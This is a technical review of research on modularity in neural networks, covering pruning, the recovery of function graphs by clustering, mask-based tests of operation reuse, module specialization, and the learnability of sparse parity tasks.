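After edge pruning on the task with the bottleneck, N90 in the second hidden layer was exactly 2 in most trials, as in the target graph. In the first layer, it fell considerably but did not reach the target graph's 3. Patil and colleagues suggest that the early rounds of pruning remove some edges from every unit. Each of the three first-layer gates needs all four inputs, so after a few rounds there may be no unit left with enough connections to compute one. They also point out that the procedure does not reward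 a network for using fewer units.

Pruning by weight size can remove different edges from two networks that compute the same function, because rescaling a unit changes which weights are small. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this on ResNet-18, an image classifier, in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*. When they randomly rescaled the trained classifier before pruning it, size-based pruning chose different weights and accuracy dropped sharply. Scoring each edge by the total path weight that runs through it always picked the same edges. Without the rescaling, the two methods did equally well at pruning levels between 10 and 80 percent. This suggests that weight size is a usable guide in a network straight from training, though not a fundamental measure of importance.

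### Pruning units first

To get the first layer down to three units, Patil and colleagues added a stage before edge pruning. It works in the same way, with training after each cut and a halving of the step after each failure, but it removes whole units along with all their connections. The starting steps were much larger, from 5 to 70 percent of the hidden units, and those above 40 percent usually worked best. Each unit gets the score

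S = |∂L/∂a × a|

where a is the unit's activation and L is the network's error on the validation rows. The derivative ∂L/∂a is the rate at which the error changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by a estimates how much the error would change if the activation fell all the way to 0. The units with the lowest scores go first. Rescaling doesn't affect this score, since a unit with five times the activation has a fifth of the slope.

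The estimate assumes that the slope of the error stays constant as a unit's output is reduced to zero, but in a well-trained network it doesn't. Suppose an output should be 1, and a single unit contributes the entire sum of 5 before the sigmoid. The error curve is almost flat there, so the unit's score is about 0.03. Removing the unit would actually raise the error by about 0.69, some twenty times as much. A vital unit can therefore rank below a less useful one. The procedure retrains after every cut and undoes the cut if accuracy doesn't recover, so a bad ranking is more likely to end the pruning early than to ruin the network.

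After units and then edges were pruned, the networks matched both target graphs on these measures. The two halves were separate, and the bottleneck network relied on three units and then two.

This last result is not very surprising, because Patil and colleagues had already shown that a network with layers of three and two units can learn the function. A procedure that keeps removing units for as long as the accuracy holds should end up near those widths whatever the dense network was doing, and N90 can never exceed the width. The match shows that the procedure finds a compact solution and that the target graph is about as compact as a solution can be, but it isn't evidence that only three of the dense network's units were important.

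Retraining adds to the doubt because the remaining weights can change after every cut and, over many rounds, settle into a different mechanism. For example, the mixed network that returns x1 and x3 uses eight connections where four would do, so pruning with retraining would tend to replace it with the direct version. Someone who saw only the pruned network would find two separate paths and might conclude that they had been there from the start.

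We can't tell from an N90 of 3 what the three units compute. They could be computing any three intermediate results that determine the next two, and the gates in the experimenter's diagram are only one such set.

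## Recovering the function graph from a pruned network

The path-weight test and N90 can only confirm a structure the researcher already has in mind. Patil and colleagues had to know which inputs went with which outputs before they could compare path weights, and they had to know that the target graph narrows to three gates and then two. In the second half of *Neural Sculpting*, they use only the pruned network's wiring to try to work out how many sub-functions it has and how these feed into one another. They use the target graph only to check the result.

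### From wiring to modules

Most algorithms for finding groups in a network look for sets of nodes with many connections among themselves. Perceptrons suit them badly, because units in the same layer never connect to each other. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that the standard Louvain algorithm, a popular choice, split up modules that belonged together in small networks trained to control movement. Patil and colleagues cluster the units of each layer separately and then join clusters across layers:

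1. For each unit, list all the units in later layers and write 1 for those it can reach along the surviving connections and 0 for the rest.
2. Within a layer, compute the cosine distance between every two lists. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no reachable unit in common.
3. Start with each unit in its own cluster and repeatedly join the two clusters whose members are closest on average. This gives one candidate grouping for every possible number of clusters.
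4. Choose the number of clusters with a modularity score, and check the extreme cases with a separability test.
5. Join clusters in neighbouring layers if nearly all their connections run between them.

The first step assumes that units working on the same sub-function feed the same later units. It ignores the size and sign of the weights, so a weak surviving connection counts as much as a strong one. It also needs a pruned network, because in a dense one every unit reaches every later unit and all the lists are identical.

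For the score, divide all the distances in a layer by their total, so that they add up to 1. Let Aᵢ be the share of distance between members of cluster i, and rᵢ the share between members of cluster i and all units in the layer, its own members included. Then

M = (A₁ − r₁²) + (A₂ − r₂²) + … + (Aₖ − rₖ²)

The squared term is the share that would fall inside the cluster by chance. Unlike Q, which counts connections, M counts distances, so a good grouping has a low M.

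Suppose the last hidden layer has four units. Units a and b both connect to outputs y1 and y2, while c and d both connect to y3 and y4. The distance is 0 within each pair and 1 between units of different pairs. Counting from both ends, there are eight distances of 1, so each becomes 1/8. If the clusters are the two pairs, neither has any distance inside it and each accounts for half the total, so M = (0 − 0.25) + (0 − 0.25) = −0.5. No other grouping does as well:

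| Grouping | M |
|---|---|
| a, b, c and d together | 0 |
| a with c, b with d | 0 |
| Each unit alone | −0.25 |
| a with b, c alone, d alone | −0.375 |
| a with b, c with d | −0.5 |

The same arithmetic gives −1/k for k equal clusters with nothing in common. Two perfectly separate clusters score −0.5 but ten score only −0.1, so a score near zero doesn't always mean a poor grouping.

### When the score can't decide

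The score M cannot show whether a whole layer is one cluster, because one cluster always scores exactly 0. Putting every unit in its own cluster always scores 0 or less, and lower is better, so even a slightly sparse random layer seems best split into single units. Patil and colleagues show this in a network trained on the graph with a reused sub-function, where the four inputs should have formed one cluster but M was lowest with four clusters.

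They therefore added a separability test. If two units reach oᵢ and oⱼ of the g later units, they should share about oᵢ × oⱼ / g of them by chance, and they count as separable if they share fewer. To check whether every unit should be its own cluster, the pipeline groups the layer into one fewer cluster than there are units, so that exactly two units are together. If those two are separable, every unit becomes its own cluster. To check whether all the units belong together, the pipeline groups them into two clusters, merges the lists of later units reached within each, and applies the same test to the two merged lists. If they aren't separable, the layer becomes one cluster.

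The pipeline runs these checks when the number of clusters in the best grouping is either two or one fewer than the number of units, or when the lowest M is above a threshold (−0.2 in the Boolean experiments). In the example, a and b stay together because they share two outputs, more than the 2 × 2 / 4 = 1 expected by chance. The two pairs remain separate because they share no outputs.

The checks can also give conflicting results. Suppose each of the four units reaches three of the four outputs and misses a different one. Any two units share two outputs, just under the 2.25 expected by chance, which points to four clusters. But any two units together reach all four outputs, so the merged lists are identical, which points to one cluster. The pipeline then uses the more statistically significant result. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the two extremes can have very similar wiring, and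 that both can resemble a random graph.

The last step joins two clusters in neighbouring layers if at least 90 percent of the connections leaving the lower cluster lead to the upper one, and at least 90 percent of those entering the upper cluster come from the lower one. A cluster that sends half its connections to each of two later clusters therefore stays a separate module, which is how a reused sub-function appears. An output joins a module if at least 90 percent of the output's incoming connections come from that module.

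### Four graphs with known answers

Patil and colleagues first tried the pipeline on four target graphs, with 36 trials for each: three widths, three depths and four random seeds. Each trial was itself a search over 70 combinations of starting steps for pruning. The counts come from Patil and colleagues' slides:

| Target graph | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Input-separable sub-functions | 36 of 36 |
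| A reused sub-function | 35 of 36 |
| Sub-functions both input-separable and reused | 36 of 36 |
| One densely connected function with no such parts | 36 of 36 |

The reused graph has two levels of gates before its outputs, but a third of the networks had only one hidden layer. Patil and colleagues found that such networks yield a single module on this graph, because the function collapses into one dense block when only three levels are available (inputs, one layer of gates, outputs). For the total to reach 35, nearly all of these trials must have counted as successes, so each network seems to have been judged against the target graph as it would look at that network's depth.

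The densely connected graph is a control that shows the pipeline doesn't find parts everywhere. It is an easy control, though, because dense wiring makes the lists nearly identical. A sparse graph with no groups would be a harder one, because the two separability checks are most likely to conflict there.

### More use, more overlap

Patil and colleagues then varied how many outputs used each of the two later gates in the reused graph, from one to eight. The success rate tended to rise with the number of outputs. They suggest that learning the two gates may not be efficient when few outputs need them.

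Counting connections makes this plausible. Suppose each of the two gates takes input from all three earlier gates and feeds r outputs. In a network with two hidden layers, the target graph then needs 12 connections into the first layer, 6 into the second and 2r into the outputs. The network could instead copy the three earlier results forward and have each output compute its own gate from them, which needs 12 + 3 + 6r connections.

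| Outputs per gate (r) | Target graph | Each output computes its own gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 22 | 27 |
| 8 | 34 | 63 |

Sharing the gates saves 29 connections when each gate has eight outputs, but only one connection and one hidden unit when each has one. The pruning procedure favours shared gates only because they need fewer parts, so it has only a weak preference for the target graph when r is 1. The rising success rate may therefore have more to do with the target graph's size advantage over alternative graphs than with how well the pipeline detects modules.

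In another experiment, the target had two sub-functions with four inputs each, and they shared between zero and four of these inputs. Patil and colleagues checked whether the pipeline correctly sorted the inputs into private and shared ones, found the two output modules, and assigned every hidden unit to one of those modules. It did all three well when the overlap was small. Success fell as the overlap grew and when fewer outputs used each sub-function.

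When the two sub-functions shared three of the four inputs, the early hidden units often merged into one module. Patil and colleagues think the networks may have learned intermediate results that serve both sub-functions, perhaps because unit pruning left them so few units. If so, the merged module describes the network correctly, and the network reuses a result that the target graph computes separately for each sub-function or not at all.

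When all four inputs were shared, some networks had one module throughout, and others had a shared early module followed by two separate ones. A few had wiring that Patil and colleagues couldn't match to any valid function graph. In one of these, two clusters in the first hidden layer fed both output modules through an intermediate module. These networks got every row of the truth table right, so their wiring does compute the function, but it may not use AND, OR and copy gates. A ReLU unit can take more than two values, so it can pass on a partial sum that no single gate would produce.

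### The same function at different depths

The next target graph has five levels, counting inputs and outputs. Two input-separable sub-functions feed one intermediate sub-function, which feeds two output sub-functions. The pipeline could recover all three kinds of sub-function from networks with at least five layers. In shallower networks, it found only the two input-separable ones and merged everything after them into a single module.

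The shallower networks still computed the function correctly, but they had too few layers to compute the intermediate result before the outputs. They had to compute both at once, so the two steps appear as one merged module. At each depth, the success rate for the version of the graph that fits that depth rose with the number of outputs using each output sub-function, as it had for the reused graph.

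Someone studying an unknown task doesn't know how many levels it has, so they can't tell whether a module is one sub-function or several combined. They could train deeper networks until the structure stops changing, but each network can need up to 70 pruning runs, which takes a lot of computation. Patil and colleagues list both the amount of computation and the dependence on starting depth as limitations, and propose searching over architectures during training instead.

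### Failed trials that found a valid graph

The paper's appendix shows that in many of the trials that failed on the five-level function, the pipeline had recovered a different graph for the same function. Patil and colleagues draw three of these alternatives, which need 2, 4 and 6 more edges than the target graph. The success rate for the whole structure counts only trials that recovered the target graph, but a trial that recovered an alternative could still count as a success for any sub-function with a matching module.

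The networks stopped at a larger solution than necessary, so training and pruning failed to find the smallest graph. But the pipeline reported the wiring that was there, so the same trial may well be a success for someone who wants to know what the network computes. A single success rate combines these cases with ones in which the pipeline grouped the units wrongly. Better pruning would help find smaller graphs, a broader answer key would credit correct reports of larger ones, and a better detector would reduce grouping errors.

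There is even less reason to call these trials failures when the alternative graphs are no larger than the one the experimenter drew, because nothing about the function then makes one graph the right answer. If each output sub-function in the five-level graph is used only once, the function has several graphs with the same number of nodes and edges. In the appendix, two trained networks with three hidden layers gave different structures, and so did two with four. Likewise, in the small three-input example, one three-gate graph reuses g and another reuses y2.

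Size also stops being a usable tie-breaker for larger tasks. *Simplifier* (2025), which presents a tool for shrinking Boolean circuits, describes finding provably minimal circuits as hopeless for functions with hundreds or thousands of inputs, as in chip design. A researcher with a task that large could tell that one graph is smaller than another, but not that either is the smallest. If a network found a smaller graph than the researcher's target graph, a strict comparison between the two would count it as a failure.

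The graph that the pipeline recovers describes the pruned network, and pruning can change how the network works. The post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* gives an example from small language models trained to have few non-zero weights. One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The examples used for pruning always paired a male and a female name, so the rule "match the first name's gender" worked as well as the rule "choose the opposite of the second name's gender". The original model mostly chose correctly even when both names had the same gender, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached a low enough error to keep, and many of these produced circuits that followed only the second rule.

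A complete truth table rules out that problem, because two mechanisms that agree on every row agree on every possible input. But pruning can still replace one valid mechanism with another. The post also reports individual units that had one role in the original model and a different one after pruning. Patil and colleagues retrain the weights after every cut, which allows even more of these changes.

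Their success criteria also cover only wiring, so a module that reads the right inputs and feeds the right outputs could still compute something other than the sub-function in the target graph. Checking the module's values would take little computation on a truth table with 16 rows. Qian and colleagues compared outputs in this way on tasks with known real-valued component functions, using networks with separate blocks built in. They found that the blocks had learned the right functions, apart from a change of scale.

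### Handwritten digits

Patil and colleagues also used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, to see whether the method works beyond truth tables. In their simpler task, the network receives two images side by side and has 20 outputs, ten for each digit. The data had 1,000 examples for every pair of digits, split 80 to 20 between training and validation. The networks had two to four hidden layers of 392, 784 or 1,568 units, so the largest had almost ten million connections. They pruned each network as long as its validation accuracy stayed at 99 percent.

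The pipeline found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. The target has the same form as the four-input graph with two halves, but these networks are far larger. The validation pairs did not appear in training, but most of their individual images probably did, because the 100,000 pairs came from only 70,000 images and were split into training and validation sets after pairing. This is the paper's best evidence that pruning can separate independent computations in a larger network, though the two parts here have no information to exchange.

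In the harder task, the two images show digits from 0 to 7, which have three-bit binary codes, and the outputs are three Boolean sub-functions of these bits. The natural target graph first recognises each digit, then converts it to bits and combines them. The pipeline usually found the three output modules. It separated the two images only in the deeper networks, and in the shallower ones it put all the early units in one module. Patil and colleagues had looked for middle-layer units that belonged to one image or one output, but these layers mostly ended up as a single module at every network depth.

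They suggest that the networks may have been too shallow. That could be right, given the results on the five-level graph, but the same explanation would fit a merged layer at any depth. Alternatively, the networks may never have formed the three-bit codes, since the training data contain only pixels and final answers, and many other internal codes for eight digits would work. Nobody has a complete function graph for recognising a handwritten digit, so unlike with the Boolean functions, there is no list of valid alternatives to compare with the merged layers.

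The network might also have modules that are not sets of units. Saha and colleagues separated functions in tanh networks along directions that mix units, and they observe that individual units in most transformer-based models also lack a clear specialization. Clustering whole units would miss such modules, even if the clustering scored well.

### Settings chosen with the answer in hand

Patil and colleagues want a method for tasks whose sub-functions are unknown, but they tuned it on the four graphs whose sub-functions they knew. They ran pruned networks through many versions of the clustering step and kept a version that recovered the target structure most often. The 143 successes in 144 trials on those graphs therefore measure how well the method fits the examples used to tune it, not how well it works on new ones.

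They tried ten combinations of distance measure and joining rule, each with four scores for choosing the number of clusters. With M or one of the standard scores, the silhouette index, all ten combinations succeeded 99 percent of the time. With either of the other two scores, all ten succeeded 49 percent of the time. So the distance measure and joining rule hardly mattered, and there is little sign that either was overfitted to the four graphs.

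The choice of score mattered a great deal, and the bad scores could be identified because the correct answers were known. On a task with an unknown answer, a researcher who picked one of the weaker scores would have got a neat set of modules and been wrong about half the time. Comparing two scores might not have helped, because the two weak ones did equally badly and may have agreed with each other.

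The experiments on reuse, overlap and depth are a better test because they use graphs outside the tuning set. Those graphs still closely resemble the four in that set, since all are small and layered with only a few sub-functions. For the images, Patil and colleagues moved the threshold on M from −0.2 to −0.3, so the separability checks ran more often, and lowered the share of connections needed to join two clusters from 90 to 60 percent.

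This second change can remove a reused sub-function from the recovered graph. Suppose cluster A sends 70 percent of its connections to a later cluster B and 30 percent to another, C, and supplies nearly all the connections into B. The Boolean setting keeps A as a separate module that feeds both B and C, while the image setting merges A with B, so the recovered graph has one fewer sub-function. Someone with a new kind of data would have to choose between these settings without knowing which graph was right.

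There is no theoretical reason to expect one setting to work in every case. Peel (2016) proved in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that no algorithm for finding groups in networks can be the best for every such problem. *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection* (2019) adds that the same graph can arise from different true groupings, and the same true grouping from different graphs. These results cover all possible problems, including many that would never arise from a trained network, so they don't show that the method fails on the tasks people care about. But they do mean that success on one family of tasks carries over to new tasks only to the extent that they are similar.

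A fairer test would choose the settings on one set of tasks and report results on another, ideally one that includes images. It would also show the recovered modules over a range of thresholds, so that readers could distinguish modules that appear only between 55 and 65 percent from those that appear at any threshold between 55 and 95 percent.

In a later paper, *How Can Knowledge of a Task’s Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025) built varying amounts of a task's known structure into networks before training, rather than recovering it afterward. Networks that could reuse a module learned more efficiently and generalized better than dense ones, including when training data were scarce.

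## Reusing one operation on different inputs

A network needs very little extra structure to send one computed result to several later units, as with the reused sub-functions in *Neural Sculpting*. If a unit already computes x1 AND x2, another output can use the result through one extra connection.

Reusing an operation on different inputs is harder. The unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes x1 AND x2, but if the task also needs x3 AND x4, that unit can't compute it because its connections come from x1 and x2. The network needs a second unit, ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1), with the same weights and bias on different connections. Training adjusts each weight separately, so learning the first AND doesn't set the weights of the second. A function graph doesn't show that the network has to learn AND twice, because it draws the two AND gates as separate nodes anyway.

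One unit could serve both pairs if they arrived at different times. ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 1) gives the AND of whichever pair is present, provided the other two inputs are 0. If both pairs are present, the output can be wrong, as when (1,0) and (1,0) produce a 1 although both ANDs are 0. A second copy of an AND gate takes only one more unit, but a second copy of something like multiplication takes many weights and many training examples.

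### Learning a mask for each sub-task

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether trained networks use the same weights when they perform the same operation twice. Their method looks for the weights that one sub-task needs:

1. Train the network on the full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a number l, and keep the weight with probability σ(l) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˡ). At the start, this probability is 0.9 for every weight.
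3. Using examples of one sub-task only, draw random masks that keep or delete each weight. Adjust the values of l by gradient descent to reduce the error plus a penalty, α times the sum of all the l values.
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5.

The masks can't rescale weights, because rescaling could change the function that the network computes. But gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and a choice between keeping and deleting doesn't have one. Csordás and colleagues therefore draw two random numbers between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂, and compute

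s = σ(l − log(log U₁ / log U₂))

They keep the weight if s is above 0.5, which happens with probability σ(l). When they calculate the gradient, they treat the choice as if it were s, which changes smoothly with l.

If the penalty strength α is too low, both masks retain weights they don't need, which exaggerates the overlap, but if it is too high, the masks lose essential weights. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the full task, raising α until accuracy began to fall and then lowering it slightly.

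Mask training tests weights in combination, whereas Shi and colleagues turned off weights one at a time, which can miss weights that compensate for each other. Both methods require the researcher to know the sub-functions beforehand, and mask training also needs examples that use only one of them. Lepori and colleagues later replaced the random masks with a deterministic method, but they still had to specify each subroutine before searching for it.

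### Addition and multiplication on the same connections

The first task tests whether a network specializes, meaning that it uses different weights for different operations. The network receives two two-digit numbers and an instruction to add or multiply them, and returns the last two digits of the result. Ten input units represent each digit, with exactly one on, so the task is also a function from bits to bits. Both operations use the same input and output units.

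Csordás and colleagues compared the masks for the two operations using two ratios. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) is the number in both divided by the number in the smaller mask. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so if it had used all of addition's weights, IoMin would have been 1, but the overall IoU would have been only 1/3.8, or 0.26, its highest possible value.

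The masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. This suggests some specialization, but deleting the weights in each mask revealed how limited it was:

| Weights deleted from the perceptron | Addition accuracy | Multiplication accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those in the addition mask | 13% | 69% |
| Those in the multiplication mask | 20% | 17% |

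If the operations had used separate weights, deleting one mask would have left the other operation intact. The LSTM, a recurrent network, did even worse, as deleting either mask reduced both operations to 6 percent or less.

The networks also failed in different ways when Csordás and colleagues kept only one operation's mask and asked for the other operation. The perceptron tended to perform the mask's operation anyway. The LSTM tended to give answers that were neither the sum nor the product, so its two operations seem to have been more entangled.

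### The same addition twice

The second task tests reuse. The network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and returns a + b and c + d, again keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair has its own input and output units. Since a perceptron can't use one adder for both sums at once, Csordás and colleagues gave it one pair at a time and set the other pair's inputs to zero. They gave the LSTM both pairs together in one version of the task and one after the other in another.

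A network that reused addition would have nearly identical masks for the two sums, except in the first and last layers, whose connections lead to different inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues found little overlap in any version. They then deleted each mask's weights:

| Network | Mask deleted | a + b accuracy | c + d accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Perceptron | c + d | 92% | 21% |
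| LSTM, pairs together | a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, pairs together | c + d | 99% | 2% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | a + b | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | c + d | 99% | 3% |

The low figures are expected, because each deleted mask includes connections from that pair's own inputs. The high figures are the evidence against reuse, because deleting a single adder that served both sums would have ruined both. The LSTM result is especially informative because a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so it could have handled the two pairs in turn.

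The method can detect sharing. Csordás and colleagues took a trained perceptron and copied the first pair's input and output weights over the second pair's, so the hidden layers had to process both pairs the same way. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers.

A further test makes the perceptron result harder to interpret. When Csordás and colleagues deleted a mask's weights only from the hidden layers, accuracy was around 90 percent on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights they had deleted. They suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each do the addition, but leave the cause open.

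Spare subnetworks can make a network look as if it computes two sums separately, even when it could reuse the same subnetwork for both. Suppose the perceptron has two adders, and each can serve both pairs. One mask might select the first adder and the other mask the second. The masks would then barely overlap, and each sum would survive the deletion of the other's mask. Training several masks for the *same* sum would help to check for this, because low overlap among them would suggest that the adders are interchangeable. Csordás and colleagues ran such a check on a small image classifier and found an average IoU of 93 percent among repeated masks, but that network may have had fewer spare subnetworks.

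Csordás and colleagues also looked for reuse across a sequence of tasks. Each task was to classify handwritten digits whose pixels had been scrambled in a new way. Relearning the first layer would be enough to undo the scrambling, so the later layers could stay the same. Yet later tasks shared under 20 percent of their weights with earlier ones while the network had free capacity, and sharing rose only once that capacity ran out. When the researchers initialized each new mask to strongly favor old weights, the later layers shared much more.

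This suggests that the failure came more from a lack of incentive to reuse than from an inability to do so. The penalty on masks was apparently as large for keeping an old weight as for using a new one, so reuse did not reduce it.

### Getting the inputs to the operation

Csordás and colleagues think routing is the obstacle. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring each pair of numbers to it in the same format and send each answer to the right place. A program does this by passing arguments to a function. In a neural network, the weights that move a value also transform it, and training has to find weights that deliver values in the same format along two different routes. The copied-weights experiment supports this explanation. The hidden layers could already add either pair, and the second pair lacked only a suitable route in and out.

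Transformers remove part of the problem because each layer applies the same weights at every position in its input. A transformer can therefore compute a × b and c × d with one multiplier if both multiplications happen in the same layer. But in a × b × c, the second multiplication uses the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

Csordás and colleagues connect the lack of reuse to failures on new combinations of familiar parts. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on the full range of commands in SCAN, a dataset in which commands such as "jump twice" have to be translated into "JUMP JUMP". They then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while "twice" appeared with other verbs. The masked networks did badly on longer commands with "jump". In the LSTM, the mask had deleted almost half of the output weights for the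 jump action. They conclude that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of general rules.

That may be too strong. A network with a single, reusable routine for "twice" would still need weights to pass "jump" to that routine, and nothing in the subset required the mask to keep those weights. The test shows that some combinations need their own weights, but these could be passing the input to the routine instead of computing "twice".

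### Building the reuse in

If routing is the hard part, the experimenter can supply it, as Patil and colleagues did in 2025. Their networks ranged from dense ones to hierarchies of modules, some of them shared. Reusing modules helped when data were scarce, which they attribute to more specialized modules and less redundancy.

In the double-addition task, such a gain could come from sharing one adder between the two sums. Each adder has to cover 10,000 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a shared adder learns from two sums per training example, while separate adders learn from one each. The shared adder could also handle numbers in one position that it had been trained on only in the other. Csordás and colleagues give the example of a × b and (c + d) × e, where c + d covers a wider range than a does. A shared multiplier trained on the second expression would also work in the first for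 values of a larger than any in that expression's training examples.

Ordinary training can miss this kind of saving even on a very simple operation. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a perceptron had to return the squares of two numbers, x and y. In 99 percent of the 1,000 training examples, y was zero, so only about ten examples gave any practice at squaring it. In almost all of 100 runs, learning y² took at least twice as long as learning x². The network had already learned to square x, but this did not give it a quick way to square y. However, even a network that reused the squaring operation would have had to learn to route y to it, and ten examples may be too few for that.

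Discovering which inputs belong together can also take many examples. Qian and colleagues found that the number of examples their networks needed to separate into modules grew exponentially with the number of inputs. A learner that knew the structure in advance could avoid this growth by treating the task as a set of one-input functions. This result concerns separation, not operation reuse, but reuse would require a network to discover at least as much about the task.

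### Separate modules can still do the same work

Building modules into a network does not ensure that each takes on the intended sub-function. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, trained a network of two recurrent modules, each with 100 units and each shown a different digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd.

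Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. The modularity score Q for such a network is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

with a maximum of 0.5. To measure specialization, they scored each module on its own digit (A) and on the other module's digit (B) and calculated (A − B) / (A + B). This gives 1 for a fully specialized module and 0 for one that serves both digits equally.

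These scores came from three measures of specialization. The first involved retraining a narrow output layer to read a digit from the module. The second involved learning a mask for each digit and counting how much of it fell in the module. The third was how similar the module's activity stayed when only one digit changed. At Q = 0.35, all three measures showed little or no specialization. The mask measure didn't rise much until Q reached about 0.4, and the other two began to rise only above 0.49.

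This is less surprising given the number of connections. With 100 units in each module, there are 10,000 possible connections in each direction. A Q of 0.35 leaves about 1,800 of them, and even 0.49 leaves about 100. The task needs only one bit to pass between the modules, but that many connections can carry far more, including the digit itself.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, got similar results with modules of 25 units. Modules specialized more when they were smaller and had fewer connections between them. When both modules received both digits, they specialized once each had too few units to recognize both digits by itself. Specialization fell when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one digit then revealed much about the other.

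*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network's weights into clusters reduced accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, a modular network scored 45.26 percent on new combinations of images, against 42.56 percent for a network without modules. Its modules closely matched the true parts of the task only when a special method was also used to set the starting weights.

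The digit task also separates specialization from operation reuse. Both modules have to recognise handwritten digits, so a fully specialized network learns that operation twice, once in each module. Béna and Goodman would give this network a perfect score, but Csordás and colleagues would count it as a failure of reuse.

Sharing weights between modules, as Patil and colleagues did, rules out this duplication. The shared module has to perform the same operation wherever the network uses it, but the sharing doesn't determine *which* operation. Take the function

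y = (x1 AND x2) XOR (x3 AND x4)

and a network that applies one shared module to each pair and combines the two results. The module could compute AND. It could also return x1 + x2 for the first pair and x3 + x4 for the second, leaving the later layers to check whether each sum is 2. Both versions reuse an operation and get every row right, but only one computes the sub-function in the target graph. If the module could return only a single bit, it would have to compute AND or its negation, because (1,1) is the only pair that the rest of the network needs to distinguish from the others.

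The gains from built-in reuse therefore show that sharing is useful once someone has decided which inputs go to which module. They provide little evidence about whether a network would find that arrangement by itself, and the results of Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary training often doesn't produce it. An intermediate experiment would provide a shared module but require the network to learn which inputs to send it. If the network learned to use the module for both pairs, that would show it can learn routing once a suitable module exists. If it didn't, the advantage of built-in reuse would depend on the experimenter choosing the routing.

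## Parity tasks built from smaller parity tasks

The sums that Csordás and colleagues used were easy enough for a network to learn separately, and the networks mostly did. A large parity can take so long to learn from scratch that training never succeeds, so reusing the results of smaller parities would help a network much more.

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Parity extends XOR to any number of bits. In a sparse parity task, the input has n bits and the label is the parity of only k of them, but the network isn't given their positions. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

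### Why parity is hard to learn

Suppose the hidden positions are 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses 1 and 2. The guess matches the label whenever x3 is 0, which is half the time. A guess with every position wrong also matches half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain that accuracy therefore can't show which guessed positions are right until the whole guess is right. A learner that relies on noisy measurements of the correlation between guesses and labels needs at least on the order of nᵏ measurements, even though about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the positions. An algorithm that treats noise-free examples as a system of equations can solve the task quickly, but gradient descent doesn't work that way.

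Reinforcement learning has the same problem when the reward depends only on the final answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that a wrong sequence of steps still produces the right parity half the time.

Finding the positions can't be the only difficulty, though. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the argument about measurements shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, not that any particular parity is hard. The parity of all n bits uses every position, so there are none to find, yet in practice gradient methods learn it no more easily than smaller parities.

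Networks can learn small parity tasks. Barak and colleagues tested 15 network configurations on parities of two to four bits, chosen from 10 to 30 input bits. With a suitable learning rate, each configuration reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. In most configurations, the error hardly changed for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

Barak and colleagues show that the gradient slightly favours the relevant positions from the start. Training gradually amplifies this difference during the flat stretch, and the error falls only once the difference is large. The flat stretch looks like random search, but none of a million runs succeeded early, as some would have by luck if the search were random.

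### Simple and composite parities

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combined 500 sparse parities in one task. Each parity used three bits from a shared set of 100. Additional inputs, called control bits, indicated which parity to return, with exactly one control bit on at a time. Some parities came up far more often than others. The loss on each parity dropped suddenly, roughly from the most frequent parity to the least, while the average loss fell smoothly.

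In this task, multitask sparse parity, no parity is part of another. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) could therefore treat the parities as independent skills in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. Their model, calibrated on one skill, predicted when a network would learn each of five skills.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, made some parities depend on others. In compositional multitask sparse parity, the sets of positions don't overlap, and several control bits can be on at once. The label is then the parity of all the bits in the chosen sets. Here is an example with the sets {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}:

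| Task bits | Label with only control bit 1 on | Label with only control bit 2 on | Label with both on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is always the XOR of the two before it, because a total is odd only when exactly one of its two parts is odd. This works only if the sets don't overlap. If both sets contained bit 3, the XOR would cancel it, but the parity of the combined set would still include it once.

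If p1 and p2 are the simple parities and c1 and c2 the control bits, one graph covers every case:

y = (c1 AND p1) XOR (c2 AND p2)
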